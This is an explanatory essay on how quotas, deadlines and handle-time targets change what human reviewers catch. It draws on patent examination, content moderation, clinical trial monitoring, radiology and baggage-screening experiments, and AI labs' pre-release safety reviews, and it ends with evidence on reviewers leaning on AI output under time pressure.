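# How speed targets for review staff change what safety reviewers catch

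## What reviewers are measured on and what they can miss

Many organisations employ people to check items one by one and stop any that have problems. Patent offices do this with applications, social media companies with posts, drug companies with clinical trial records, and AI companies with new models before release. A safety reviewer, in the broad sense, is anyone whose job is to find reasons not to release something, approve it or leave it in place.

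Employers want reviewers to find problems and to get through their work. Completed work is much easier to count, so most employers count it, and many set targets for it. People in other trades have long asked whether such targets make reviewers find fewer problems. The same question now applies to AI companies, where a safety review may have to end by a chosen launch date.

### The terms

A throughput metric is any measure of how much a reviewer clears or how fast. It can be a quota of items to finish in a set period, a target for handle time (the time a reviewer spends on one item), or a deadline for deciding a particular item. It can also be a backlog goal for the whole office, such as shrinking the queue to a certain size or having no item in it older than a certain age.

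A quota and a handle-time target both directly limit how long a reviewer can spend on each item. For example, a reviewer who must finish twenty items in forty hours has an average of two hours for each. A deadline or a backlog goal doesn't necessarily shorten that time. In content moderation, most of the time between a user's complaint and a decision is spent in a queue, according to *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), so a company can meet a deadline by hiring more moderators as well as by hurrying them.

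A miss is a real problem that the reviewer lets through. A false alarm is a sound item that the reviewer wrongly flags. Which is worse depends on the item. Where a post threatens imminent physical harm, TSPA suggests that it may be worth accepting several false alarms for every miss. Recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer finds. Nobody can calculate it in ordinary work, because nobody knows how many real problems the reviewer missed.

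The default outcome is what happens to an item if the reviewer runs out of time before reaching a finding. Time pressure leads to missed problems if the organisation lets unfinished items pass, and to delays and complaints from the people waiting if it holds them.

### Four reviewing jobs

A patent examiner decides whether an invention deserves a patent. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) had 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal year 2024 and received about 527,000 new applications that year, according to *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The examiner asks whether the law allows patents on this kind of thing, whether the invention is new, whether it would have been obvious to a specialist, and whether the applicant has described it clearly. To judge newness and obviousness, the examiner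 searches prior art, meaning earlier patents and technical literature. This search can take about half of the 20 hours an examiner has for an average application. The USPTO measures speed mainly with a quota based on the examiner's rank, field and hours. The typical miss is a patent on something that already existed. An examiner who stops searching before finding the earlier invention can't use it to reject the application, and may grant the patent.

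A content moderator decides whether posts break the law or the rules of the service. Moderators generally see only posts that a user has reported or software has flagged, according to *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which the British communications regulator Ofcom wrote after talks with six companies. If a harmful post is never flagged, the platform has missed it, but no moderator had a chance to catch it. Moderators may have handle-time targets or quotas, and laws can add deadlines. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 gave services 24 hours after a complaint to take down obviously illegal posts and, with some exceptions, seven days for other illegal ones. A flagged post often stays up until a moderator reviews it, but a few services, such as the children's app Lego Life, publish nothing until a moderator has seen it.

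A clinical trial monitor checks the hospitals and clinics where a trial takes place, for the company or institute that runs it. The monitor checks whether each participant consented, whether staff followed the trial's written plan and reported serious side effects, and whether the figures in the trial database match the patients' medical records, which is slow to check. Monitors' speed is usually measured against a budget of visits and days on site, and against deadlines for visit reports and for closing the database before the analysis. Any figures the monitor doesn't get to stay in the database as the hospital or clinic entered them.

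A safety reviewer at an AI lab tests a model before release, writes or checks the report on its risks, or advises the people who decide on the launch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, staff run automated tests on each covered model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research itself. They write up the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, which can accept them or ask for slower work, such as having human experts try to draw dangerous help out of the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had begun rewriting these rules.

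OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, gives an example of what such a reviewer can find. OpenAI concluded that its model Astra, with the right tools and access, could discover unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This put Astra over the threshold OpenAI calls Critical, so it needed stronger safeguards.

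Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts draft a risk report, colleagues look for gaps in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced assessors from four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) who examine the company's models and safeguards on site.

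AI labs mostly measure reviewers' speed against deadlines. Some deadlines come from the lab's own safety rules. Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, separately from its model releases, and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Other deadlines come from release dates set for reasons other than the safety review, and journalists have reported shortened testing at AI labs. OpenAI's written policy is that, by default, a covered model waits for its tests.

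The lab's reviewer also differs from the other three in what counts as an item. An examiner or a moderator reviews many fairly small items. A lab releases few models by comparison, and each is a very large item that may contain many problems or none. For the lab's reviewers, recall means the share of problems *within one model* that they find, and there is no record of thousands of similar decisions to average.

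### Why high accuracy can hide misses

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 items, of which 20 are harmful, and never raises a false alarm. At 90% recall, the reviewer finds 18 of the 20 and misses 2. Those 2 are the only mistakes, so overall accuracy is 99.8%. If the reviewer hurries and recall falls to 70%, the misses triple to 6, but accuracy falls only to 99.4%.

| Recall | Harmful items missed | Overall accuracy | Chance that a perfect recheck of 100 random items turns up no miss |
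| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2 | 99.8% | 81% |
| 70% | 6 | 99.4% | 53% |
| 0% (passes everything unread) | 20 | 98.0% | 12% |

Accuracy barely moves because 980 of the items are harmless, and the reviewer gets those right by doing nothing. If *p* is the share of harmful items and there are no false alarms, accuracy is 1 − *p*(1 − recall). With *p* at 2%, accuracy is 100% with perfect review and 98% with no review at all. A manager who sees the pile cleared in half the time, with accuracy down 0.4 percentage points, could easily conclude that the faster pace is worthwhile.

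Spot checks help less than one might expect. Even if a second reviewer rechecks a tenth of the work and makes no mistakes, which is a generous assumption, the check finds none of the hurried reviewer's errors about half the time (last column).

Real quality scores can have this weakness. The error rate in TSPA's guide is the share of decisions that a recheck finds to be wrong, whatever kind of mistake they are. Companies regularly break it down by type of error, which helps, provided that the recheck takes in enough harmful items to say anything about misses. The rarer the harm, the harder that is. YouTube estimated that in early 2023 between 8 and 10 of every 10,000 views were of content that broke its rules, according to Ofcom. Somebody who judged a random sample of those views and called every one of them fine would be right about 99.9% of the time. (Moderators' own queues presumably contain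 far more harm than that, since users and software have already picked the posts out.)

### Why organisations set speed targets

Slow review also harms people, and they are often easier to identify than those harmed by something a reviewer missed. Patients go without an effective drug while a regulator reviews it. While a patent application is pending, neither the inventor nor competitors know what rights to expect. In April 2026 the USPTO had 776,995 applications that no examiner had yet acted on, down from 837,928 in January 2025, and its goal for the year was to have almost none that would wait longer than 36 months. The office estimates that cutting the wait by one week is worth about $35,000 to the average US company. It also reported that it exceeded all its legal compliance targets while the queue shrank. The agency is reporting on its own success, but its aim of shortening the wait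 is reasonable.

The case for speed is even stronger with online posts, because a post can keep doing harm while it waits for review. Ofcom gives the hypothetical example of a moderately harmful post that draws 10,000 views an hour. If it waits in a queue for six hours, it gets 60,000 views before a moderator reads it, however careful the review is.

A fast reviewer can find more problems than a careful one. Suppose one moderator checks 30 posts an hour at 90% recall, another checks 45 at 70%, and 2% of the posts are harmful. The first finds 0.54 harmful posts an hour and the second finds 0.63. If unread posts stay online, the second moderator does more good. The queue may also never run out, because beyond the posts that software flags with confidence there is a larger pool that it rates as less likely to be harmful. Ofcom doubts that "clearing the backlog" means much in this setting. The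 argument doesn't apply to patents or AI models, at least where every item is eventually reviewed, because a faster reviewer then shortens the wait but still misses a larger share of the problems.

Review time can also be wasted. Clear guidelines, highlighted keywords and a better screen layout can all reduce handle time, according to TSPA, and there is no obvious reason they would lower recall. An employer who never measured time would have trouble telling wasted time from careful review. Past some point, extra care may also add little. USPTO officials told GAO that more time per application brings diminishing returns, and that surveys suggest applicants are satisfied with current speed and quality. But applicants want their patents granted, and the harm from a wrongly granted patent falls largely on others.

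The patent office acknowledges the trade-off, calling the balancing of quality, time and cost a "well-documented challenge", according to Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025). It is unclear how much recall a reviewer loses for each hour saved, and whether anybody would notice.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No public study measures how speed targets affect safety review inside AI labs, so any answer has to be inferred from other trades and from what people at the labs have told journalists. Theory can explain why and when a reviewer on a quota would search less, but not how much less. In laboratory experiments, researchers plant the problems and can calculate exactly what share of them reviewers catch, though the tasks are usually simple and nobody's career depends on them. Natural experiments study working reviewers whose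 time changes because of a rule or calendar unrelated to the items under review. Researchers mostly have to infer the misses from later events, such as a court striking down a patent. Randomised trials are the best guide to cause and effect, but the relevant ones compare heavier with lighter monitoring of clinical trials, which is not quite the same as comparing one monitor with and without a time limit. Workers know which checks they skip first when time runs short, which no dataset records, but they may have a grievance, and their accounts can't supply a rate. Official auditors can demand internal records and see how an organisation scores quality, but they rarely have a comparison group that would let them link a miss to a target. Press reports are among the few sources on AI labs. They often rely on a handful of unnamed people, and they can establish that a lab cut its testing time without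 establishing that the testers missed anything.

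## Why a speed target changes what a reviewer looks for

Economists usually start with a model of a worker with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) introduced it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with the example of schoolteachers. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' scores on tests of basic skills, the teachers may drill those skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

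An employer can count exactly how many items a reviewer clears, but when a search finds nothing, the record looks much the same whether the reviewer was careful or careless.

### A worker with two tasks

In the model, the worker divides effort between a measured task (here, clearing items) and an unmeasured one (searching each item thoroughly). Effort tires the worker and benefits the employer. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a reward, α, for each unit of measured work.

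The worker adds effort to the measured task until the strain of one more unit matches the reward for it, which α sets. The unmeasured task earns nothing extra, so the worker does it only until it becomes a burden. If both tasks draw on the same hours or attention, a higher α leads the worker to clear more items, which makes each further hour of searching more tiring, so the worker searches less.

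The employer's best reward is

α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + N)

B₁ is what one more unit of clearing is worth to the employer, and B₂ is what one more unit of searching is worth. k is how much searching the worker gives up for each extra unit of clearing. N grows with the error in the measure and with the worker's dislike of unpredictable pay.

Being able to count cleared items exactly is a weak reason to reward reviewers for clearing them. The count has almost no error, so N is close to zero and the best reward is about B₁ − kB₂. Suppose an extra hour of clearing is worth $50, an extra hour of searching is worth $80, and the reviewer gives up half an hour of searching for each extra hour of clearing. The best reward is then $10 an hour. If an extra hour of searching is worth $100, the best reward is zero. If the reviewer works a fixed shift with no slack, k is 1, so any reward for clearing is a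 mistake unless clearing is worth more than searching.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used the model to explain why homeowners rarely write a bonus for finishing on time into a remodelling contract, even though delays are common and disruptive, while commercial builders' contracts often have such clauses. A commercial buyer can specify and check quality, but a homeowner mostly can't, so a bonus for speed would risk bad workmanship. In the version of the model for this case, the job is worthless without some unmeasured care, and the worker finds an hour on either task equally tiring. The best contract then has no reward for speed. On a flat wage, the worker is willing to put in some hours and divide them as the employer asks, but with any reward for speed, however small, the worker spends every hour on speed.

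That result is extreme because it rests on extreme assumptions. A strong reward can be harmless if the two tasks help each other. For example, a moderator who learns the rules better may become both faster and more accurate. A strong reward can also work if the employer measures care as well as output. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality closely. They also show that employers can do better by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, but they doubt that this works for speed and attention to detail, which are usually part of the same piece of work.

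Many reviewers have a quota rather than a payment per item, and may lose a promotion or their job if they miss it. Someone paid per item can choose to clear fewer items and earn less, but a quota that makes reviewers work faster than they otherwise would fixes their average time per item. The employer's loss then depends on what the reviewers would have found with more time.

### Easy problems and deep problems

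Suppose a reviewer has the same small chance of finding a given problem in every minute of searching. The chance of finding a problem of kind *k* within *t* hours is then 1 − exp(−λₖt), where λₖ measures how quickly the reviewer tends to find that kind. Researchers who study searches for lost objects use the same formula. For example, *Optimal Search for an Object with a Random Lifetime* (Nakai, 1982) gives each box that might contain the object its own λ.

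Take an easy problem with λ = 0.5 per hour, which a reviewer would need two hours to find on average, and a deep one with λ = 0.05, which would take 20. (The rates are invented, but 20 hours is about a patent examiner's usual allowance.)

| Hours of review | Recall, easy problems | Recall, deep problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 100% | 86% |
| 20 | 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 99% | 39% |
| 5 | 92% | 22% |

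Cutting the review from 20 hours to 10 lowers recall on easy problems by less than one percentage point, but the reviewer misses more than a third of the deep problems that the longer review would have found.

A quality check could easily fail to detect this. If 95 of every 100 problems in the check are easy, measured recall falls only from 98% to 96%. The problems in a check will probably be mostly easy, because the checker has to find them too. Someone who rechecks an item for two hours has a 63% chance of finding an easy problem that is still there and a 10% chance of finding a deep one. The checker therefore misses most of the deep problems that the reviewer missed, and these never count against anyone's score. Rechecking every item instead of a sample wouldn't fix that.

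In practice, a reviewer often has to choose between checks, rather than looking for both kinds of problem at once as assumed so far. Suppose that easy and deep problems are equally common and equally serious, that each kind needs its own search, and that the reviewer wants to find as many problems as possible. With 20 hours, the best plan is to spend 6 on easy problems and 14 on deep ones. With 10 hours, it is to spend 5.1 on easy problems and 4.9 on deep ones. Halving the total time therefore cuts the search for deep problems by about two thirds. Recall on deep problems falls from 50% to 22%, while recall on easy ones falls only from 95% to 92%. With less than about 4.6 hours, the reviewer shouldn't look for deep problems at all.

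A reviewer with too little time can end up looking for easy problems first without being lazy or chasing a bonus. This is sensible unless the deep problems are much more serious, in which case a good reviewer would protect time for them.

Both kinds have a fairly close match in patent examination. To reject an application because the invention isn't new, an examiner needs one earlier document that covers it. To reject it as obvious, the examiner usually starts from a document that covers part of the invention and pieces together the rest from others, which takes longer. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners made fewer obviousness rejections as their time per application shrank.

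Some direct evidence supports the shape of the curve. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger had 416 airport screeners look at 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a homemade bomb. They fitted each screener's results with a curve of this type, plus some time for things other than searching. On average, the fitted curve accounted for about 80% of the variation in how detections built up over time. But these searches lasted seconds, and the researchers didn't compare longer and shorter time limits.

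The formula also assumes that the reviewer searches at random and may check the same place twice. If the reviewer is perfectly systematic and never repeats a check, recall rises in a straight line until the search has covered everything. If that takes 20 hours, stopping at 10 finds half the problems. Ghylin and colleagues note that inspectors' results usually fit random search well. However, someone who examines a single AI model for weeks may work more systematically than someone looking at a suitcase.

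### What happens when time runs out

Suppose that 40% of patent applications have a disqualifying problem, that all these problems are deep, and that reviewers never raise a false alarm. If applications pass by default, reviewers with 20 hours approve 75% of them and reviewers with 10 hours approve 84%, and all the extra approvals are mistakes.

American patent law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't give a reason for rejecting it has to grant the patent. Frakes and Wasserman therefore expected a shortage of time to cause too many grants, rather than more errors in both directions, and grant rates did rise as examiners' time shrank. They thought it unlikely that hurried examiners would mainly write vague rejections instead, because granting a patent requires almost no written justification, while an applicant can answer a weak rejection and make more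 work for the examiner.

A shortage of time can have the opposite effect when holding the item is the quickest option. From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Doctors could meet the target by admitting a patient before they knew what was wrong. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found a large spike in departures at four hours. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been placeholders, since those patients used hardly any additional hospital care.

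The target also appears to have saved lives. Affected patients waited 21 minutes less on average, and their death rate over the next 30 days was 14% lower. Gruber and colleagues credit the shorter waits, because the fall in deaths differed between groups of patients whose waits had changed by different amounts, but not between groups whose chances of admission had changed by different amounts. The policy covered the whole country, so they had no unaffected group for comparison and had to estimate what waits would have been without it. Still, this is a serious counterexample to the claim that speed targets always make the work worse. In this case, waiting was itself dangerous, and doctors in a hurry erred towards caution.

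Doctors near the end of a shift behave similarly without any target. Chan found in *The Efficiency of Slacking Off* that they spend less time on each new patient and run up higher costs. An early abstract of that research, *Clocking Out* (2014), reported an 18% increase in the chance of admission.

An AI lab may hold a model back by default until it has been tested for safety. How much protection this gives depends on when the lab considers a test finished. A search for dangerous behaviour has no natural end, because a tester who has found nothing after ten hours could always search for another ten. If the lab only requires that someone ran each test on a list, a model can pass after a shallow search. This rule then protects against skipped tests much better than against rushed ones.

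### Quotas and the end of the period

Most quotas set a minimum amount of work and a deadline. A reviewer who must finish ten items in two weeks gets no more credit for finishing one early than for finishing it on the last day, and may get little or none for an eleventh. This tempts reviewers to put work off and rush at the end. The US patent office counts examiners' work every two weeks, and *Procrastination in the Workplace* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2016) reports that examiners completed nearly half of their first substantive reports immediately before the deadline.

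Bunching can lower recall even if the reviewer works the same total hours. If the reviewer has 80 hours for ten items and spends eight on each, the search formula gives 98% recall for easy problems and 33% for deep ones. If the reviewer spends 12 hours on each of the first five and four on each of the rest, recall falls to 93% for easy problems and 32% for deep ones. Recall falls more for easy problems because a reviewer finds most of them in the first few hours on an item, and the rushed items lose some of those hours. This is the reverse of what happens when the employer cuts everybody's time. A quality check should therefore be better at noticing a rush before the deadline than at noticing an allowance that is too short all year round.

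Frakes and Wasserman (2024) found in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* that examiners were much less likely to allow an application on first review just before the deadline. The rushed examiners issued what the researchers call "shotgun" rejections, which were poorly thought out and easy for the applicant to overcome. This seems at first to conflict with the argument about defaults.

The two findings concern different stages. An examiner who rejects an application on first review gets another chance to examine it properly, whereas granting it is final. By the end of the review, an examiner who still has no good reason to reject must grant. In both cases a hurried reviewer makes the decision that takes the least time and trouble, and the organisation's rules determine which decision that is.

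### Whether the lost time mattered

One objection is that the last hours of a review find very little. This is true of the easy problem in the table, where the second ten hours add less than a percentage point. No search should go on forever, and factory inspection engineers have long calculated the best working speed by weighing the cost of time against the cost of errors, as in *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy*.

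In the search model, a reviewer should continue as long as the chance that a problem remains, times λ, times the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of another hour. Suppose an hour costs $100 and 5% of items have a problem. If the problem is easy and would do $10,000 of harm, the reviewer should stop after about two hours. If it is deep and would do $1 million of harm, the reviewer should stop after about 65 hours. Diminishing returns can justify a short review in the first case but not in the second, so an average over all problems is a poor guide.

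More time won't prevent every miss, because a screener may look straight at a bomb and not recognise it. Ghylin and colleagues distinguish these recognition errors from failures to search the right spot, and training may be a better remedy for recognition errors than extra time. In their study, screeners who had done an average of 88 sessions on a training program took 5.7 seconds to identify a bomb, compared with 9.1 seconds for those who had done none. If most misses are recognition errors, a speed target does less damage than you would expect from the search model.

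An employer could test this by seeding the real work with items that have known problems. If reviewers find as many seeded deep problems in 10 hours as in 20, the extra hours were worth little. Finding the same number of easy problems in both cases would not settle the question, because the search model also predicts that.

Another reply is that reviewers under a target give up idle time but search as much as before. The best evidence comes from the patent office, which in 2011 kept its two-week quota and added bonuses based on how many days examiners took to finish reviews. The share of first reviews finished on the last day of the period fell by about half, and the signs of shotgun rejections almost disappeared. Frakes and Wasserman compared senior examiners, whose incentives had changed more, with junior ones. They found that applications moved faster, and they found no loss of accuracy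 when they checked American decisions against those of the European Patent Office, which applies similar standards and spends more on each application.

So reviewers can work faster without becoming less accurate. But the reform mainly changed when examiners did their work. It didn't cut the hours they had for each application, which the office had raised by two the year before. The reform is therefore good evidence that pressure on waiting time can be harmless, but much weaker evidence about pressure on search time. Work logs could help show which kind of time a target has cut. If the gaps between items shrink while reviewers open as many documents and run as many searches per item as before, the target has removed idle time. If reviewers run fewer searches per item, their recall on seeded deep problems would show whether the lost searches had been useful.

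In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers take some pleasure in working, up to a limit, which is why a flat wage can be the best contract. One could still object that reviewers care about their work, or at least fear blame, and won't let it slide to meet a speed target. But pride in the work is at least as good a reason to do without speed rewards as to think them harmless.

The model can also show how far pride would keep a reviewer searching carefully. Suppose a reviewer gets some satisfaction from each hour of careful searching, but less from each further hour. The reviewer stops searching when the next hour would bring less satisfaction than the reward for spending it on clearing items. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive this condition for the personal business that employees do on company time, but it also fits pride in one's work. A larger reward for speed always reduces searching, though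 by less for a proud reviewer. Because shift hours are limited, a proud reviewer under a tight quota has to work unpaid evenings or miss the target. If reviewers worked those evenings after a quota rose and their recall held steady, they would be maintaining quality out of pride, through unpaid work.

Fear of blame probably works more selectively than pride. A reviewer can expect trouble over an easy problem that a colleague notices next week. A deep problem may not surface for years, by which time the reviewer may have changed jobs and nobody may remember who checked the item. Fear of blame would then push a hurried reviewer even further towards easy problems. Researchers should be able to distinguish the two motives by seeding two sorts of problem that are equally hard to find, one that reviewers expect to come out soon and one that they expect to stay hidden. If recall under a tighter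 target held up only for the problems expected to come out soon, that would point to fear of blame, since pride should protect recall for both.

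## Laboratory experiments on inspecting faster

Many experiments that compare inspection speeds use medical scans or X-rays of luggage, which take seconds or minutes to check.

### Radiologists at double speed

Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) tested five experienced radiologists at a hospital in New Jersey on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist read 12 scans at normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty in half the time. Keen (2015) reports in *The tradeoff dilemma* that a normal reading took just over ten minutes on average. An experienced radiologist then checked the reports.

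Radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 reports at normal speed (10%) and 16 in 60 at double speed (27%). These counts don't show whether they also raised more false alarms when hurried.

The study was a very small pilot. Even if all 120 reports were independent, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 30 percentage points. They weren't, because they came from only five people, two of whom made more mistakes than the rest at both speeds. Four of the five missed more when hurried and one missed fewer. If speed made no difference, at least four of the five would still do worse when hurried about 19% of the time.

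Five of the 16 problems that radiologists missed when hurried were in the simplest scans. Sokolovskaya and colleagues concluded that hurried radiologists can miss obvious problems as well as subtle ones, which doesn't fit the search model's prediction that hurrying barely lowers recall on easy problems. But they graded the complexity of the whole scan, and a simple scan can contain a problem that is hard to see.

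In *Lung lesions*, Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988) showed four observers chest X-rays of 40 patients with obvious lung cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 healthy people, at four different viewing times. The observers noticed the obvious cancers almost every time, even in a quarter of a second. They missed more cancers with a second or less than with four seconds or more, but four seconds was about as good as unlimited time. They missed some subtle cancers however long they looked. As the model predicts, rushing reduced detection most for the subtle cancers.

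### Busy shifts and slow readers

Hospital records cover far more scans than laboratory experiments, but nobody assigns the reading speeds. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 250,000 scans that specialists at one American medical centre read between 2014 and 2020. The centre's quality checks found 1.34 errors per 1,000 scans on shifts of 19 scans or fewer, and 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90. (The paper gives this increase as 226%, but 3.03 is 2.26 times 1.34, an increase of 126%.) The rate fell to 2.07 on shifts of 91 or more, but there were few of those.

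I would not lean hard on the exact ratio.

Ivanovic and colleagues chose the boundaries between groups to give the strongest statistical result, which tends to exaggerate differences. The checks also caught only a fraction of the errors. Ivanovic and colleagues cite major error rates in radiology of 2% to 6%, or 20 to 60 per 1,000 scans, while this centre recorded 2.36 errors of all kinds per 1,000. They also couldn't adjust for the difficulty of the scans. They suspect that busy shifts contain more simple scans, which would hide some of the harm.

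An earlier analysis from the same centre shows why such records are hard to interpret. Errors were more common on busier shifts, but also in scans that took longer to read, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* gives average reading times of 16.3 minutes for scans with an error and 14.8 minutes for the others. Presumably difficult scans take longer and are easier to get wrong. An experiment that assigns the reading speed avoids this problem, even with only five participants.

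Comparisons between fast and slow radiologists suggest a much smaller effect. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, an analysis of 4,862 bowel scans, radiologists who took 16% longer over clear scans had a polyp detection rate only about 1% higher. Slower radiologists were not clearly more or less likely to be right when they reported a polyp. If the same relationship held for one person working faster, halving the reading time would lower detection by only a few percent. But some radiologists are probably fast because they are skilled, and hurrying a slower colleague wouldn't make them more skilled. A two-year study at a London teaching hospital also found that speed seemed to matter less than other human and technical factors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020).

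### Searching luggage against the clock

In simulated baggage screening, researchers can count misses and false alarms separately. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, showed 45 novices 240 X-ray images each, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Some participants had ten seconds per image and others had five. Participants uncovered each image a piece at a time with a mouse, so the researchers could see how much they searched. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* reports that screeners at busy checkpoints average three to five seconds per image, so five seconds is a realistic limit, although those screeners don't have to uncover images with a mouse.

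With the shorter time limit, misses rose by 9.4 percentage points, from about 5% of the weapons to about 15%. False alarms rose by 4.0 points. The hurried participants were worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones and also wanted more evidence before flagging a bag. Some of the extra misses may have come from images that participants didn't answer in time, which counted as safe.

*Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* (El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2026) describes an earlier baggage experiment by McCarley, in which participants told to favour speed looked at fewer places and spent less time on each. They still recognised a weapon as well as before once they looked directly at it. Their misses were failures of search rather than recognition, and more time should prevent misses of that kind.

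El Iskandarani and Riggs ran their own virtual reality experiment, in which 39 students looked for a named object among 24 in a living room. A three-second limit lowered accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. The limit mostly cut off searches that had started in the wrong part of the room. It didn't make people faster in searches that took less than three seconds anyway. Every room contained the object, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms.

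Some objects also earned points towards a cash prize. Under the time limit, participants were 6 to 7 percentage points more accurate on these than on objects worth nothing, but they were no more accurate on objects worth ten points than on those worth one. Without the limit, points did not affect accuracy. Rewarding people for finding things can therefore recover some of the accuracy lost to a deadline, at least in a 45-minute session.

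### Rare problems and haste

At least half the items in these search experiments contained a target, a far higher share than most reviewers see. Jeremy Wolfe and other visual search researchers have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* lists this among the well-established difficulties of baggage screening. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, rarity makes people less willing to flag a bag, but no worse at telling bags with targets from bags without them.

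Haste does make them worse at it, so the two effects can multiply. Suppose each item gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0 for sound items and on *d* for bad ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. If a share *p* of the items are bad, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should flag an item when the impression exceeds

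d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d

When bad items are rare, the second term raises the bar. It raises it further when *d* is small, because a reviewer with weak evidence should rely more on the fact that most items are fine. Rieger and colleagues measured a *d* of 2.81 with ten seconds and 1.96 with five. Putting those values into the formula gives these miss rates:

| Share of items that are bad | Misses with 10 seconds | Misses with 5 seconds |
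| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 8% | 16% |
| 10% | 27% | 56% |
| 2% | 49% | 84% |

Rushing raises the miss rate by 8 percentage points when half the items are bad, and by 35 points when 2% are bad. False alarms would fall slightly in the 2% case, so a manager who tracked only wrongly flagged items would see an improvement.

The calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Reviewers who fear misses more would flag more items and miss fewer problems. Rieger and colleagues didn't vary how many bags contained weapons, but they put 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. Participants found weapons equally well everywhere when they had ten seconds to search, but when they had five, their miss rate was 4.8 percentage points higher for weapons in the other three quarters.

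But more time alone may not fix the problem. Wolfe and colleagues slowed people down in a search for rare targets, with no apparent effect on their errors. Someone who expects to find nothing can take longer without searching any better.

### Software defects

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a research review, describes a software testing experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen in which time pressure had more favorable results. Testers under time pressure each found fewer defects, but more per hour. An employer who pooled the results of several hurried testers could have found 71% more defects with the same total effort, or about as many with 59% less effort.

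In the search model, two independent ten-hour searches find as many defects as one twenty-hour search. The gain therefore suggests that testers worked faster under pressure, or that different people notice different defects. This is a good argument for replacing one slow review with several quick, independent ones, although someone has to sort out the duplicates. An employer who halves the time and keeps one reviewer will find fewer defects.

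Counting defects can also miss changes in how serious they are. When Mozilla moved its Firefox browser to rapid releases, the number of bugs didn't rise, but the number described as "showstoppers" did, according to *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017). The review also includes findings that time pressure causes more errors in complex tasks than in simple ones and affects experienced workers less.

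### Checking AI output

A reviewer who is short of time may rely on an AI system's answer. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in view. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

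Without AI, the countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, errors were smaller, at 11.7 without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Participants also moved closer to the AI's estimate under the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the estimate) to 1 (adopting it), the average rose from 0.49 to 0.55.

Rosbach and colleagues then looked at whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic tests. Participants who had been right on their own switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate in 19 of 280 cases without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it. The average size of these mistakes grew from 19 percentage points without the countdown to 28 with it. With so few cases, this is only suggestive, and some people might have changed their estimates on a second look without any AI.

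*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, found that more experienced staff relied less on the AI. It also notes that earlier experiments had mixed results on whether haste increases reliance. In the baggage experiment, an automated aid that was right 85% of the time gave advice on half the images. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that hurried participants relied on it more.

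The timing of the AI's answer may matter more. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. People who could use a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but worse ones when they had 30. The extra 20 minutes greatly helped people who began alone but barely helped those who began with the chatbot. Looking for defects is a different task, but if the pattern carries over, a longer deadline will do little to help reviewers who start from an AI's verdict.

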